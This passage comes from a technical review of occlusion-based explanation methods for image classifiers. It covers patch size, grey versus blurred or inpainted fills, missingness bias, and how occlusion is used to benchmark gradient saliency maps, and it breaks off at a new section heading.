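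Singh and colleagues address this by hiding patches during training. They divide each training photograph into a grid and hide each square with a probability of one half, choosing new squares every time the photograph is used. Sometimes the dog's face is hidden, and the network must classify the dog from its legs. They leave the test photographs complete. To get a box, they use a class activation map, which is the sum of the last feature maps, each multiplied by its weight for the class.

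When the program was given the correct label, the share of correct boxes from an AlexNet of this kind rose from 54.90% to 58.75%. The share rose more, from 50.40% to 59.27%, in a version whose class score depends only on the strongest position in each feature map rather than on the average over all positions. This fits the argument well, because a network that needs only one strong position benefits least from responding to the rest of the object.

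Neither result tests occlusion maps, since Singh and colleagues drew all their boxes from class activation maps. They also write that hiding patches at test time has no significant effect on localization. That claim is too strong, because Bazzani and colleagues hid regions only at test time, and their recall fell when they ignored the resulting drops in classification score.

Hiding patches in training also made some boxes too large, because a network pushed to use more than the most discriminative part of an object can start using things outside the object. With parts of a fence hidden, the network learned to recognize "fence" partly from the houses that fences tend to surround, and its box then included some of the house. In another photograph, the box included both a bird and its reflection.

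### How wide should the patch be?

The size of the patch limits how finely an occlusion map can show anything. Suppose a part of the object $w$ pixels wide matters, and the output falls in proportion to how much of it the patch covers. As a patch $k$ pixels wide slides across, the drop stays above half its maximum over a stretch of about

$$\max(w,k)$$

pixels. An eye 10 pixels wide therefore looks 35 pixels wide under a 35-pixel patch and 90 pixels wide under a 90-pixel one. A box drawn at half the maximum would have the width of the patch, not the eye.

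A very small patch avoids this blur but may hide too little to affect the output. On an image 224 pixels wide, a 10-pixel patch covers 0.2% of the area, a 35-pixel patch 2.4%, and a 90-pixel patch 16%. If most of a large object stays visible wherever the patch goes, the map will be nearly flat or will highlight one decisive detail.

Selvaraju and colleagues compared patches 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels wide on a photograph containing a tiger cat. They preferred 35 pixels as a "good trade-off between sharp results and a smooth appearance". They judged this by eye on one example and did not score the maps against true boxes. The map that looks best may not give the most accurate box, and a width that suits a cat filling half the photograph may be useless for a distant bird. Bazzani and colleagues used boxes of several sizes for their sliding baseline, which at least allows for objects of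 different sizes.

### Enlarged hearts on chest X-rays

Medical images often come with a diagnosis but no outline of the abnormality, so a localization method that needs only labels is attractive. Islam, Aowal and colleagues (2017), in *Abnormality Detection and Localization in Chest X-Rays using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied Zeiler and Fergus's method to classifiers for several conditions. They slid a 40-pixel patch across each X-ray and marked the 20% of the area where the classifier gave the lowest probability of disease when the patch covered it. They made the patch black because X-rays are mostly grey, so a grey patch hid little.

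The test for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, used 50 X-rays with the condition and 50 without. The marked area lay around the heart, which the paper describes as "consistent for most examples". The paper doesn't report how much this area overlapped with outlines drawn by a radiologist. The heart lies near the middle of every frontal chest X-ray, so a fixed mark in the centre would often have covered it too. The rule also always marks 20% of the area, so it would have marked something even if no region had much effect.

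Islam and colleagues suggest from these maps that the heart and its immediate surroundings are enough to diagnose cardiomegaly, because hiding the lungs seemed to matter little. The usual rule for diagnosing it by measurement compares the size of the heart with that of the chest or lungs. Hiding a single patch is poor evidence that this comparison is unnecessary, because the network may still be able to judge the width of the chest from the parts left uncovered.

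In pulmonary edema, where fluid collects in the lungs, some of the marked area fell outside the lungs. Islam and colleagues say this happened because a wide patch can cover part of a lung even when the patch's centre is outside it. The method failed for small abnormalities such as lung nodules and bone fractures. Islam and colleagues do not determine whether it failed because the patch was too large or because the classifiers were responding to something else.

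In 2018 Daniel Kermany and colleagues used occlusion to check a network that diagnoses eye disease from retinal scans. Shaw reports in *AI, Transfer Learning, and Retinal Disease*, a summary for the American Academy of Ophthalmology, that they trained the network on 108,312 scans and that it correctly diagnosed 96.6% of 1,000 test scans. Shaw also reports that the occlusion tests confirmed that the network was using the right features, but gives no figure for how accurately the tests located them.

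### Help from the boxes that nobody was supposed to use

Weakly supervised object localization means finding objects with a classifier trained only on labels. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) found that most of the progress reported in the years after class activation maps appeared was illusory. Over those years, the published share of photographs with both the label and the box right rose steadily, from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet and from 49.4% to 62.3% on a collection of bird photographs.

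The methods have settings, such as the threshold that turns a map into a box. Researchers had often chosen these settings by checking the results against true boxes, sometimes those of the test photographs, so some methods had benefited more than others from information that none of them should have used. Singh and colleagues chose thresholds of 20% of the map's maximum for one network and 30% for another after looking at a few results on training photographs. A fixed threshold can also favour one method over another, because the best value depends on the data and the network.

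Choe and colleagues gave every method the same number of true boxes for choosing its settings (ten per class on ImageNet) and scored each one at its best threshold. None of the five newer methods, including *Hide-and-Seek*, improved much on plain class activation maps. Training a network directly on those few boxes gave better results than any of these methods. Choe and colleagues left out occlusion and input-gradient methods because researchers had seldom included them in the standard comparisons. An occlusion map also needs a threshold, though, along with a patch size, a step and a fill.

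They also show that labels alone can be insufficient, even in principle, to locate an object. Suppose a program scores each small piece of a photograph by the probability that a photograph containing such a piece is labelled "duck". Say the duck's head scores 0.9, the water 0.6, and the duck's feet, which are seldom visible, 0.4. Any threshold low enough to keep the feet also keeps the water, so no threshold keeps only the head and feet, even though every score is correct.

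The same problem can arise with an occlusion map. If hiding the water lowers the probability of "duck" more than hiding the feet does, an accurate map has to show that, and the box drawn from it will fit the duck less well than one drawn from a map that wrongly left out the water. Localization scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network computes. Choe and colleagues suggest changing the training data instead, by adding photographs of water without ducks and of ducks with visible feet. Torralba and Efros had proposed the first of these remedies for boats.

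Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues report in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) that researchers still used true boxes to choose among trained models and to set the threshold. When Murtaza's team chose models by class labels alone and set the threshold from the image itself, localization became significantly worse. They recovered most of the loss by using automatically generated boxes in place of hand-drawn ones. Results on ImageNet and the bird photographs were then comparable to those from the usual procedure.

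## What does a grey patch do to a network besides hiding something?

A grey patch hides the pixels beneath it, but it also adds a flat surface with four sharp edges to the photograph. Few ImageNet photographs contain anything like it, so the covered photograph is out of distribution, meaning unlike the images the network trained on. When the patch lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", the cause might have been the missing face, the added patch, or both, but Zeiler and Fergus attributed the whole drop to the missing face.

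### Zero is still an input

The case for grey as a neutral fill rests on arithmetic. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average ImageNet pixel is 0.485 red, 0.456 green and 0.406 blue, a slightly warm grey, and a patch of exactly that colour becomes a block of zeros once the program has subtracted the average. Where the patch fills a filter's whole window, every weight multiplies zero and the response reduces to the filter's constant:

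$$z_k(i,j) = b_k$$

Bazzani and colleagues describe this as equivalent to setting the corresponding units in the convolutional layers to zero, which is only roughly true. If $b_k$ is positive, it passes through rectification, so the feature map has the value $b_k$ across the patch, and later layers add their own constants. Many units also have windows that extend beyond the patch. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, a 35-pixel patch can contain the whole 27-pixel window of a layer 2 unit but never the 139-pixel window of a layer 5 unit, which always combines the grey with the surrounding pixels.

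The edges cause more trouble than the constants. A filter 7 pixels square, applied to a single colour channel, might have weights of +1 in its left three columns, 0 in the middle column and −1 in its right three. On a blank wall that is 0.5 brighter than the average, the two sides cancel and the response is zero. If a grey patch is placed on the wall with its left edge running down the middle of the filter, the left columns still contribute $21\times0.5=10.5$, the right columns contribute nothing, and the response is 10.5. The patch has hidden only blank wall but has produced a strong signal for a vertical edge. The signal grows with the contrast between the fill and its surroundings, so the same grey produces a stronger one on a white wall than on a road.

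A patch of zeros represents an area of average colour without texture, which could be an overcast sky or wet tarmac. The network has no separate value for a missing pixel, so smooth grey can count as evidence for some labels and against others.

### The outline that stays behind

A patch can also hide less than it appears to. When Bazzani and colleagues filled the exact segments, the outlines remained and the score fell less, so they hid rectangles instead. A rectangle hides the outline, but it also hides some of the surrounding background, so the drop in score can't be attributed to the object alone.

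They gave no figures for this effect, but Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) measured something close to it in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. They cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs along its outline and filled the hole in four ways. A classifier labelled 92.3% of the original photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 26.4% when the bird was replaced with a blur, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with background that an inpainting program generated to match the rest of the picture, and 4.4% with random noise.

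The grey birds were thus easier to recognize than the generated backgrounds, which fits the idea that the outline reveals something about the bird. But noise also leaves the outline visible, and it produced the lowest accuracy of all, presumably because it also disrupted the classifier's use of the remaining background. Accuracy after removal therefore depends on both what the fill leaves visible and what it disrupts, so low accuracy does not prove that the bird was removed cleanly.

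### A fall where no object was hidden

Agarwal and Nguyen also slid a patch 53 pixels wide across a photograph of a nail, once with a grey fill and once with generated content. With grey, the network's probability for "nail" began to fall while the patch was still far from the nail, and the map showed a large blob around it. With generated content, the probability stayed fairly steady until the patch reached the nail, and the map fitted the nail closely. The photograph, the network and the patch positions were the same, so the difference came from the fill.

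Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the probability changed by 0.09 on average when the grey patch covered a square outside the object's box, and by 0.04 when the inpainter filled the same square. The difference, 0.05, is a rough estimate of the disturbance that grey adds. It may be too high, because an inpainter that replaces water with more water leaves the evidence from the water in place.

An error of this size would hardly matter for the Pomeranian, whose probability ranged from about 0.1 to 0.9. For the Afghan hound, whose probability probably never reached 0.30, it could account for a good part of the fall. (The comparison is loose, since Agarwal and Nguyen used a newer network, ResNet-50, and Zeiler and Fergus's patch size is unknown.)

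Replacing the grey patch with a generated fill improved localization only slightly. In Agarwal and Nguyen's test, boxes from the grey patch were wrong for 41.9% of photographs, and boxes from the generated fill were wrong for 38.95%. Drawing one box around the whole photograph did about as well, with an error the paper gives as 39.7% in one place and 38.56% in another. But the maps made with generated fills changed less than the grey-patch maps as the patch grew from 5 to 53 pixels, on two of three similarity measures.

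### Averaging over what might have been there

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, took up Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's idea of averaging the prediction over the values that the missing part might have had. If $r$ is the hidden region and $x_{\setminus r}$ the rest of the photograph, the probability without the region is

$$p(c\mid x_{\setminus r}) = \sum_{x_r} p(x_r\mid x_{\setminus r})\;p(c\mid x_{\setminus r},x_r)$$

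They compared it with the original probability on a logarithmic scale, as a weight of evidence:

$$\mathrm{WE} = \log_2\frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)} - \log_2\frac{p(c\mid x_{\setminus r})}{1-p(c\mid x_{\setminus r})}$$

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko drew replacement values without regard to the rest of the input. Zintgraf and colleagues made them depend on the neighbouring pixels, which can change a map greatly. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.90, and a patch then covers one of the dog's eyes. The probability falls to 0.30 if the patch is grey, 0.40 if it shows unrelated content, and 0.50 if it shows plain fur. Patches taken from the same place in other photographs show a suitable eye 2% of the time, but someone who can see the rest of the face would expect an eye with 90% confidence and fur otherwise.

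| Fill | Average probability of "dog" | Fall | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.30 | 0.60 | 4.39 |
| Patches from other photographs | 0.41 | 0.49 | 3.69 |
| Content that fits the rest of the face | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.55 |

The eye is the most important spot on the first map and barely visible on the last, although the network computes the same function in every row. A region stands out under the last fill only if it influences the output and is hard to predict from its surroundings, as Zintgraf and colleagues acknowledge. They regard a predictable region as redundant. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know what information the region adds to the picture, but it can mislead someone who wants to know which pixels the network used.

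Their own sampler was much less capable than the ideal one in the example. It filled each 10-by-10-pixel patch using only the 96 pixels bordering it in a 14-by-14 square, drawing the values from a multivariate normal distribution. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) points out that such a local model ignores the wider context. A border of fur would suggest more fur, not an eye, so the fall in the example would be about 0.40 instead of 0.04. In the ostrich and saxophone examples, at least, the maps did concentrate more on the object than maps made with patches from other photographs. With ten samples for each patch position, one map took about 20 minutes for AlexNet and 70 for a larger network.

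### Blur and generated content

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, preferred blur and replaced the moving square with a mask that a program adjusts. The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 1 leaves the pixel alone and 0 deletes it. If $\Phi(x;m)$ is the photograph after deletion and $f_c$ the score for the class, the program looks for

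$$m^{*}=\arg\min_m\;\lambda\,\|\mathbf 1-m\|_1+f_c\bigl(\Phi(x;m)\bigr)$$

The first term penalizes the amount deleted and the second penalizes the score that remains, so the result should be the smallest deletion that destroys the classification.

The program sometimes lowered the score without deleting the object. In one photograph, it left a pole in place and drew sharp, unnatural marks in the sky, which lowered the score just as well. Constant colours and noise made this easier than blur did, because they create stronger contrasts. To discourage it, Fong and Vedaldi smoothed the mask, built it from a coarse grid and shifted it slightly at random. A sliding square is safer in this respect because nobody optimizes its shape to lower the score, so it can disturb the network only by accident.

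Blur keeps the colours and the broad layout, so it is a good fill only if the class depends on finer detail, and often it doesn't. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 photographs completely, the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32, compared with roughly 0.001 or 0.003 for guessing. A map made with this fill can show only the part of an object's influence that blurring removes.

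Filling the hidden region with generated content avoids both the flat square and the leftover colours. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) argue that grey, noise and blur test how a classifier responds to images from outside its training distribution. They instead looked for the region that would change the output most if replaced with plausible alternatives. They compared six fills on 1,971 photographs, and the strongest inpainter produced maps with the smallest share of their area outside the object's box. Like other localization scores, this is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a fill that moved every map onto the object would score well even if it concealed the network's use of context.

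The inpainter also makes mistakes. Chang and colleagues got fewer artefacts by looking for the smallest region that preserved the label while the inpainter replaced everything else. Agarwal and Nguyen found that the same inpainter, given only a bird, filled the background with feathers and beaks. They therefore had it replace the object and keep the background, which was closer to what it had learned to do. Even then, the inpainter can restore the object if the hole is small and the object is large, as it did when their patch covered part of a freight car. A small fall at that position shows that the inpainter could predict the missing part from the rest of the car, not that the network had ignored that part.

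### Three choices behind every map

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) put these methods and about 25 related ones into one framework. They argue that each method follows from three choices: how to remove part of the input, which model behaviour to record, and how to sum up the results. All the methods in the table record the prediction itself. LIME, a widely used method, hides random combinations of segments and gives each segment a weight so that the weights together approximate the output.

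| Method | How it removes a region | How it sums up the results |
|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus's patch | Zeros | Effect of removing each region by itself |
| Zintgraf and colleagues | Average over content that fits the surroundings | Effect of removing each region by itself |
| Fong and Vedaldi | Blur | A region whose removal makes the output low |
| Chang and colleagues | Generated content | A region that keeps the output high |
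| LIME for images | A default colour | A weight for each segment |

The framework helps show which comparisons are fair. A map from Fong and Vedaldi differs from a 2013 occlusion map in both its fill and its summary, so a better result can't be credited to blur alone. Agarwal and Nguyen's nail experiment is more informative because they changed only the fill.

Covert and colleagues also argue that averaging has a special status among ways of removing pixels. If the output is supposed to be the probability of a label given only the visible pixels, the rules of probability require an average over everything the hidden pixels might contain, weighted by how likely each possibility is given the visible ones. Zintgraf and colleagues tried to approximate this average. The argument is sound for estimating that probability, but other questions may need a different fill. In the example of the dog's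 eye, the average would give the correct probability for someone who could not see the eye, but show little about how much the network relied on it. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so in practice every such average depends on some model of what photographs look like.

### Mazes and crossword puzzles

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) provide the most direct evidence that a plain fill does more than hide part of an image, in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, then had a ResNet-50 classify the photographs as more and more squares were blacked out. When half of each photograph was black, the network's answers had shifted towards a few unrelated labels, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a photograph with scattered black squares somewhat resembles. Jain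 and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

The order of removal made little difference, and the network's predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were removed first. Once a quarter of the photograph was black, the new predictions had little to do with the original ones. Filling the squares with the average colour gave much the same results as black, so the zeros in the earlier arithmetic did little to prevent the bias. Blurring the squares reduced it, but people could still roughly make out the subject of a completely blurred photograph.

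Agarwal and Nguyen had seen the same thing with grey. When they greyed out random segments of 100,000 photographs, the classifier put about 20.5% of the images into just three classes: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). When the segments were filled with generated content instead, the classifier spread its labels almost evenly across the classes.

Jain and colleagues then made LIME maps with eight fill colours and compared the most important squares for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet-50, the maps agreed little more than random ones. Maps made with two shades of grey would probably have agreed better, because the eight colours were extreme, each mixing red, green and blue at either zero or full strength. Still, a map that depends so much on an arbitrary colour is poor evidence about the photograph.

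These results apply less strongly to a single moving patch. A quarter of the photograph is 49 squares, each with its own edges, while one 35-pixel patch covers 2.4% of the image and has four edges. Jain and colleagues also found a weaker bias with very large squares. Their experiment is a serious objection to LIME and to any test that removes many pieces at once. For one patch, the difference between 0.09 and 0.04 is more relevant.

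### Leaving a hole instead of filling it

A convolutional network needs a number at every position, so a removed region has to be filled with something. A vision transformer can process an image with regions missing. It cuts the photograph into squares and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that includes the square's position. Its later layers compare the tokens with one another and accept any number of them. Jain and colleagues removed a region by leaving out its tokens and keeping the remaining ones at their original positions.

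With this method, most predictions from a transformer similar in size to the ResNet-50 stayed the same even when large parts of the photograph were removed. When a prediction changed, the new label was usually related to the old one. The transformer's LIME maps were necessarily identical across fill colours because no fill colour reached the network. Part of the advantage came from the transformer itself, which was less affected than the ResNet-50 even when both received blacked-out squares.

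*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports the same contrast in a handful of examples. Transformers classified the photographs correctly when the masked tokens were dropped, while a ResNet-50 misclassified the masked versions. The paper also claims that dropping tokens causes no missingness bias, but a handful of examples can't establish that. The positions of the remaining tokens still show the shape of the gap, so an object's outline could reveal what it is, much as it did for Bazzani and colleagues. Incomplete sets of tokens also fall outside the training data of a transformer trained only on complete photographs.

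More recent work suggests that transformers need care too, at least when someone paints over the image. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible, its answer changed to "healthy". To measure the bias over many scans, they compared how often the model gives each answer with and without masking:

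$$D = \sum_c P_{\text{masked}}(c)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{masked}}(c)}{P_{\text{clean}}(c)}$$

If a model labels half of the complete scans "healthy" and half "tumour", but labels 80% of the masked scans "healthy", $D$ is about 0.19. Some of this shift may not be bias, because a model should choose "healthy" more often when the mask hides the tumour. But the shift persisted when Sridhar and colleagues did not mask the central area, where tumours were most likely to be.

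They leave the model unchanged and pass its class scores $z$ through one extra layer, $Wz+b$, which they train to recover the model's original answer from its scores on the masked input. On medical images, text and tables, this often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining the model or changing its design. They conclude that the bias is often superficial, but say it may be harder to remove from some kinds of model. They also found that XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees from tables, was more biased on two of the medical datasets when it used its built-in support for missing values.

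The correction's extra layer learns to restore the original answer even when the mask has hidden the tumour itself, so it could also cancel some of the drops in score that an occlusion map should show. The layer adds only six parameters to a model with two classes but 1,001,000 to an ImageNet model with 1,000 classes, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that a large number of classes can lead to overfitting.

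### When grey is good enough

Fong and Vedaldi argue that what an explanation means depends on what the changes to the input mean. If so, each way of filling the hidden region measures something different. A grey patch measures how the network would respond if someone stuck a grey card on the photograph. Blur measures how it would respond without the fine detail, and an average over plausible content estimates what it could predict without seeing the region. Generated background comes closest to showing the same scene without the object. Each is a legitimate counterfactual, but none is a neutral way to hide the region.

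Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network used the object or its surroundings. The grey card stands in for removing the object from the scene, and whether it is an adequate substitute depends on the size of the effect. For the Pomeranian, the probability varied by about 0.8 as the same card moved around the photograph. The card disturbed the network wherever it was, so the disturbance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between positions. Grey is a reasonable choice when the result is a large fall in one compact patch and the object isn't itself smooth and grey. Repeating the map with noise and generated content instead of grey would show whether the fall depended on the card's colour.

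Grey patches are a poor choice for measuring small effects. In the earlier example with 40 background tiles, covering each tile lowered the probability by less than 0.005. Agarwal and Nguyen's results suggest that a grey patch adds a disturbance about ten times that size. A faint mark in the background of an occlusion map could therefore come from the network's use of context or from the edges of the grey square.

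## How did hiding pixels become a check on gradient-based pictures, and is it independent?

In December 2013, a month after Zeiler and Fergus posted their paper, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) at Oxford described a much faster way to find the pixels that influence a classification in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They computed the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass. Other backward-pass methods followed, and they often gave different maps for the same photograph. To choose among them, researchers returned to hiding pixels. If a map marks the right pixels, covering them should lower the output more than covering others.

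### The slope at a point and the effect of removal

Close to a photograph $I_0$, the score $S_c$ for class $c$ behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixel values:

$$S_c(I)\approx w^{T}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each entry of $w$ is the rate at which the score changes with one colour value of one pixel. For the gradient saliency map, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest magnitude among each pixel's three entries. Taking the magnitude discards the sign, so the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

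They expected the marked pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the map to draw boxes around objects. Thresholding the map could have missed much of an object, because the gradient may pick out only its most distinctive part. Instead, they took the top 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the bottom 30% as samples of the background's, and had a segmentation program divide the whole photograph by colour. In the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, which accepted five labelled boxes per photograph, their method got no box right for 46.4% of the photographs, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on hand-drawn boxes.

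The 46.4% error depends on the colour segmentation and the network's labels as well as the gradient. The segmentation lowered the error by finding much of the object's extent, and wrong labels raised it. On the validation photographs, the network left the correct label out of its five guesses 17.7% of the time, and those cases counted as errors however accurate the box was.

Even a perfectly computed gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a pixel, while occlusion measures the effect of replacing the pixel altogether. For example, the function $f(x)=\min(1,x)$ rises until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the derivative is 0, so a saliency map would leave this input blank, yet setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Something similar can happen whenever a network has more than enough evidence for a label.

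The gradient can also be large for an input that hardly matters. The function $f(x)=0.5+0.01\sin(100x)$ stays within 0.01 of 0.5. At $x=0.628$ its derivative is almost 1, but setting $x$ to 0 changes the output by only 0.0003.

The gradient and the effect of hiding a pixel differ even for a weighted sum. If pixel $p$ has value $x_p$ and weight $w_p$, the gradient is $w_p$, while setting the pixel to zero lowers the score by $w_p x_p$. A pixel that is already zero can therefore have a large gradient, although hiding it this way doesn't change the score.

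Integrated gradients, one of the methods that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examine in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, comes closer to removal. It averages the derivative along the whole path from a baseline $\bar x$ to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x)=(x-\bar x)\int_0^1 f'\bigl(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

For $\min(1,x)$ at $x=2$ with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the result is $2\times0.5=1$, which equals the effect of removing the input. With many pixels, the two no longer match exactly, because the path changes all the pixels together while a patch changes only a few. The method also needs a baseline to represent an absent pixel, and choosing one raises the same problem as choosing a fill for the patch.

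### Removing regions in the order of the map

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned removal into a score for any attribution map. The map ranks the regions $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L$ of a photograph from most to least important. A program then replaces them in that order:

$$x^{(0)}=x,\qquad x^{(k)}=g\bigl(x^{(k-1)},\,r_k\bigr)$$

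Here $g$ fills a region with random values. The program records the class score $f$ after each replacement, and the final score is the average fall over all steps and photographs:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}f\bigl(x^{(0)}\bigr)-f\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr)\right\rangle$$

AOPC stands for area over the perturbation curve. If replacing three regions in the order one map ranks them takes the class score from 10 to 6, 4 and 3, the AOPC is $(0+4+6+7)/4=4.25$. If another map ranks the same regions in the opposite order, and the class score falls to 9, 7 and 3, the AOPC is $(0+1+3+7)/4=2.75$. Both maps lead to the same final image, but the first ranks the influential regions earlier.

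Samek and colleagues divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the top 100, or 15.7% of the area, with random values. They repeated this ten times with different values. They used 5,040 photographs each from ImageNet and two collections of scenes, MIT Places and SUN397. They used a network trained on ImageNet for the ImageNet photographs and another trained on Places for both scene collections.

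Samek and colleagues compared gradient saliency, the deconvnet and layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues had used on pictures of boats and horses. Relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three collections. The deconvnet came second and clearly beat replacing squares in random order. The gradient came last, and on SUN397 it did worse than random order. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the network having been trained on a different collection of photographs, which made its gradients unreliable. On Places, the same network's gradients beat random order, at least for the first replacements.

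Sebastian Bach helped develop relevance propagation, the winning method, and also co-wrote the comparison. Samek and colleagues reply that nothing in the test rewards relevance propagation's rule for dividing up the score, and that seems right. The test is less fair to the gradient, which predicts the effect of small changes, not of replacing squares with random values. The deconvnet was also used differently than in 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus projected single activations in the convolutional layers; Samek and colleagues started from the class output.

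They also compared the maps' file sizes, because they thought a good map should be sparse and free of noise. On ImageNet, the average map took up 177 kilobytes for the gradient, 164 for the deconvnet and 154 for relevance propagation. File size can show how tidy a map is but not how faithful it is, since an empty map would compress best.

### Occlusion as the reference

Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as the standard for judging how faithful Grad-CAM's maps were. They needed a reference that reflected the network's behaviour on images close to the original photograph, and they called occlusion an "obvious choice". They measured the rank correlation between each method's maps and occlusion maps, averaged over 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC.

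| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| Class activation map | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

Guided backpropagation combines the rectification rules of the gradient and the deconvnet, so a signal passes back through a unit only if the unit was active and the signal is positive. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting picture by the coarser Grad-CAM map. The c-MWP method sends probabilities down through the layers and contrasts one class with the others.

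Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than all existing methods. Its correlation was higher than those of the three other methods they list, but all the correlations are weak. A rank correlation of 1 means that the patches rank in the same order on both maps, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. If the values on the two maps follow a joint bell curve, Grad-CAM's correlation of 0.254 means that two patches chosen at random come in the same order on both maps about 59% of the time. The figure is 56% for guided backpropagation and would be 50% by chance.

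A low correlation may also hide good agreement about the object. Imagine that two maps give their highest values to the same share $q$ of the patches but otherwise rank the patches at random. Their rank correlation is then

$$\rho=3q(1-q)$$

which is only 0.27 when $q$ is 10%. Grad-CAM could therefore have agreed with occlusion about which patches mattered most and still scored about 0.25, because the order of the many unimportant patches counts too. Slight agreement across the whole photograph could produce the same number.

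Selvaraju and colleagues do not report how well occlusion maps correlate with one another, which would have helped to interpret these figures. A correlation of 0.254 is respectable if changing the patch width or the fill reduces the correlation between two occlusion maps to 0.4, but poor if such maps usually correlate at 0.9.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced two scores and a new way of making maps, which is itself a form of occlusion. For each mask, a program keeps or blacks out the cells of a coarse 7 by 7 grid at random, enlarges the grid with soft edges to cover the photograph, and shifts it slightly. It then classifies the masked photograph. After $N$ masks $M_i$, the importance of pixel $\lambda$ is

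$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the photograph by the mask pixel by pixel, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average visibility of a pixel. A pixel gets a high value if the class probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

The deletion test starts with the complete photograph and sets pixels to zero, from most to least important, until the image is black. Its score is the area under the curve of class probability, so lower is better. The insertion test starts with a heavily blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. For a single photograph, the deletion score is almost the AOPC with its sign reversed, because the AOPC is the starting output minus the average height of the curve. But Samek and colleagues stopped after replacing 15.7% of the photograph, while the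 deletion test replaces all of it, so much of the area under the deletion curve comes from pictures that hardly resemble photographs.

Petsiuk and colleagues give a good reason for not using hand-drawn boxes. A correct map sometimes has to mark an object's surroundings, as with the earlier duck on the water. A map scores better on the deletion test for marking the surroundings if removing them lowers the class probability.

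Their reasons for choosing the fills are less reassuring. They use blur for insertion because revealing regions on a plain background can create false evidence, such as an oval that the network mistakes for a balloon. For deletion they use a constant colour, even though it creates sharp edges, because a good classifier can often recover a small blurred region from its surroundings. They write that the aim of deletion is to "fool the classifier as quickly as possible". Fooling a classifier is easier than removing its evidence, so a rapid fall in the classifier's score doesn't guarantee that the map found the evidence.

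The table gives their results on the ImageNet validation photographs for two networks.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |

RISE scores best in every column and the sliding patch scores worst, but some of the differences are small. On VGG-16, RISE's deletion score beat LIME's by only 0.0034, and its standard deviation between runs was 0.0025.

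The comparison with the sliding patch also depends on the settings. Petsiuk and colleagues moved a 64-pixel-wide patch 8 pixels at a time, which gives 21 positions along each side of a 224-pixel image, or 441 forward passes. RISE used 8,000 passes on ResNet-50 and 4,000 on VGG-16. The sliding patch was nearly twice as wide as the 35 pixels that Selvaraju and colleagues preferred, so a narrower patch with more positions might have done better.

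### Randomizing the network instead of the photograph

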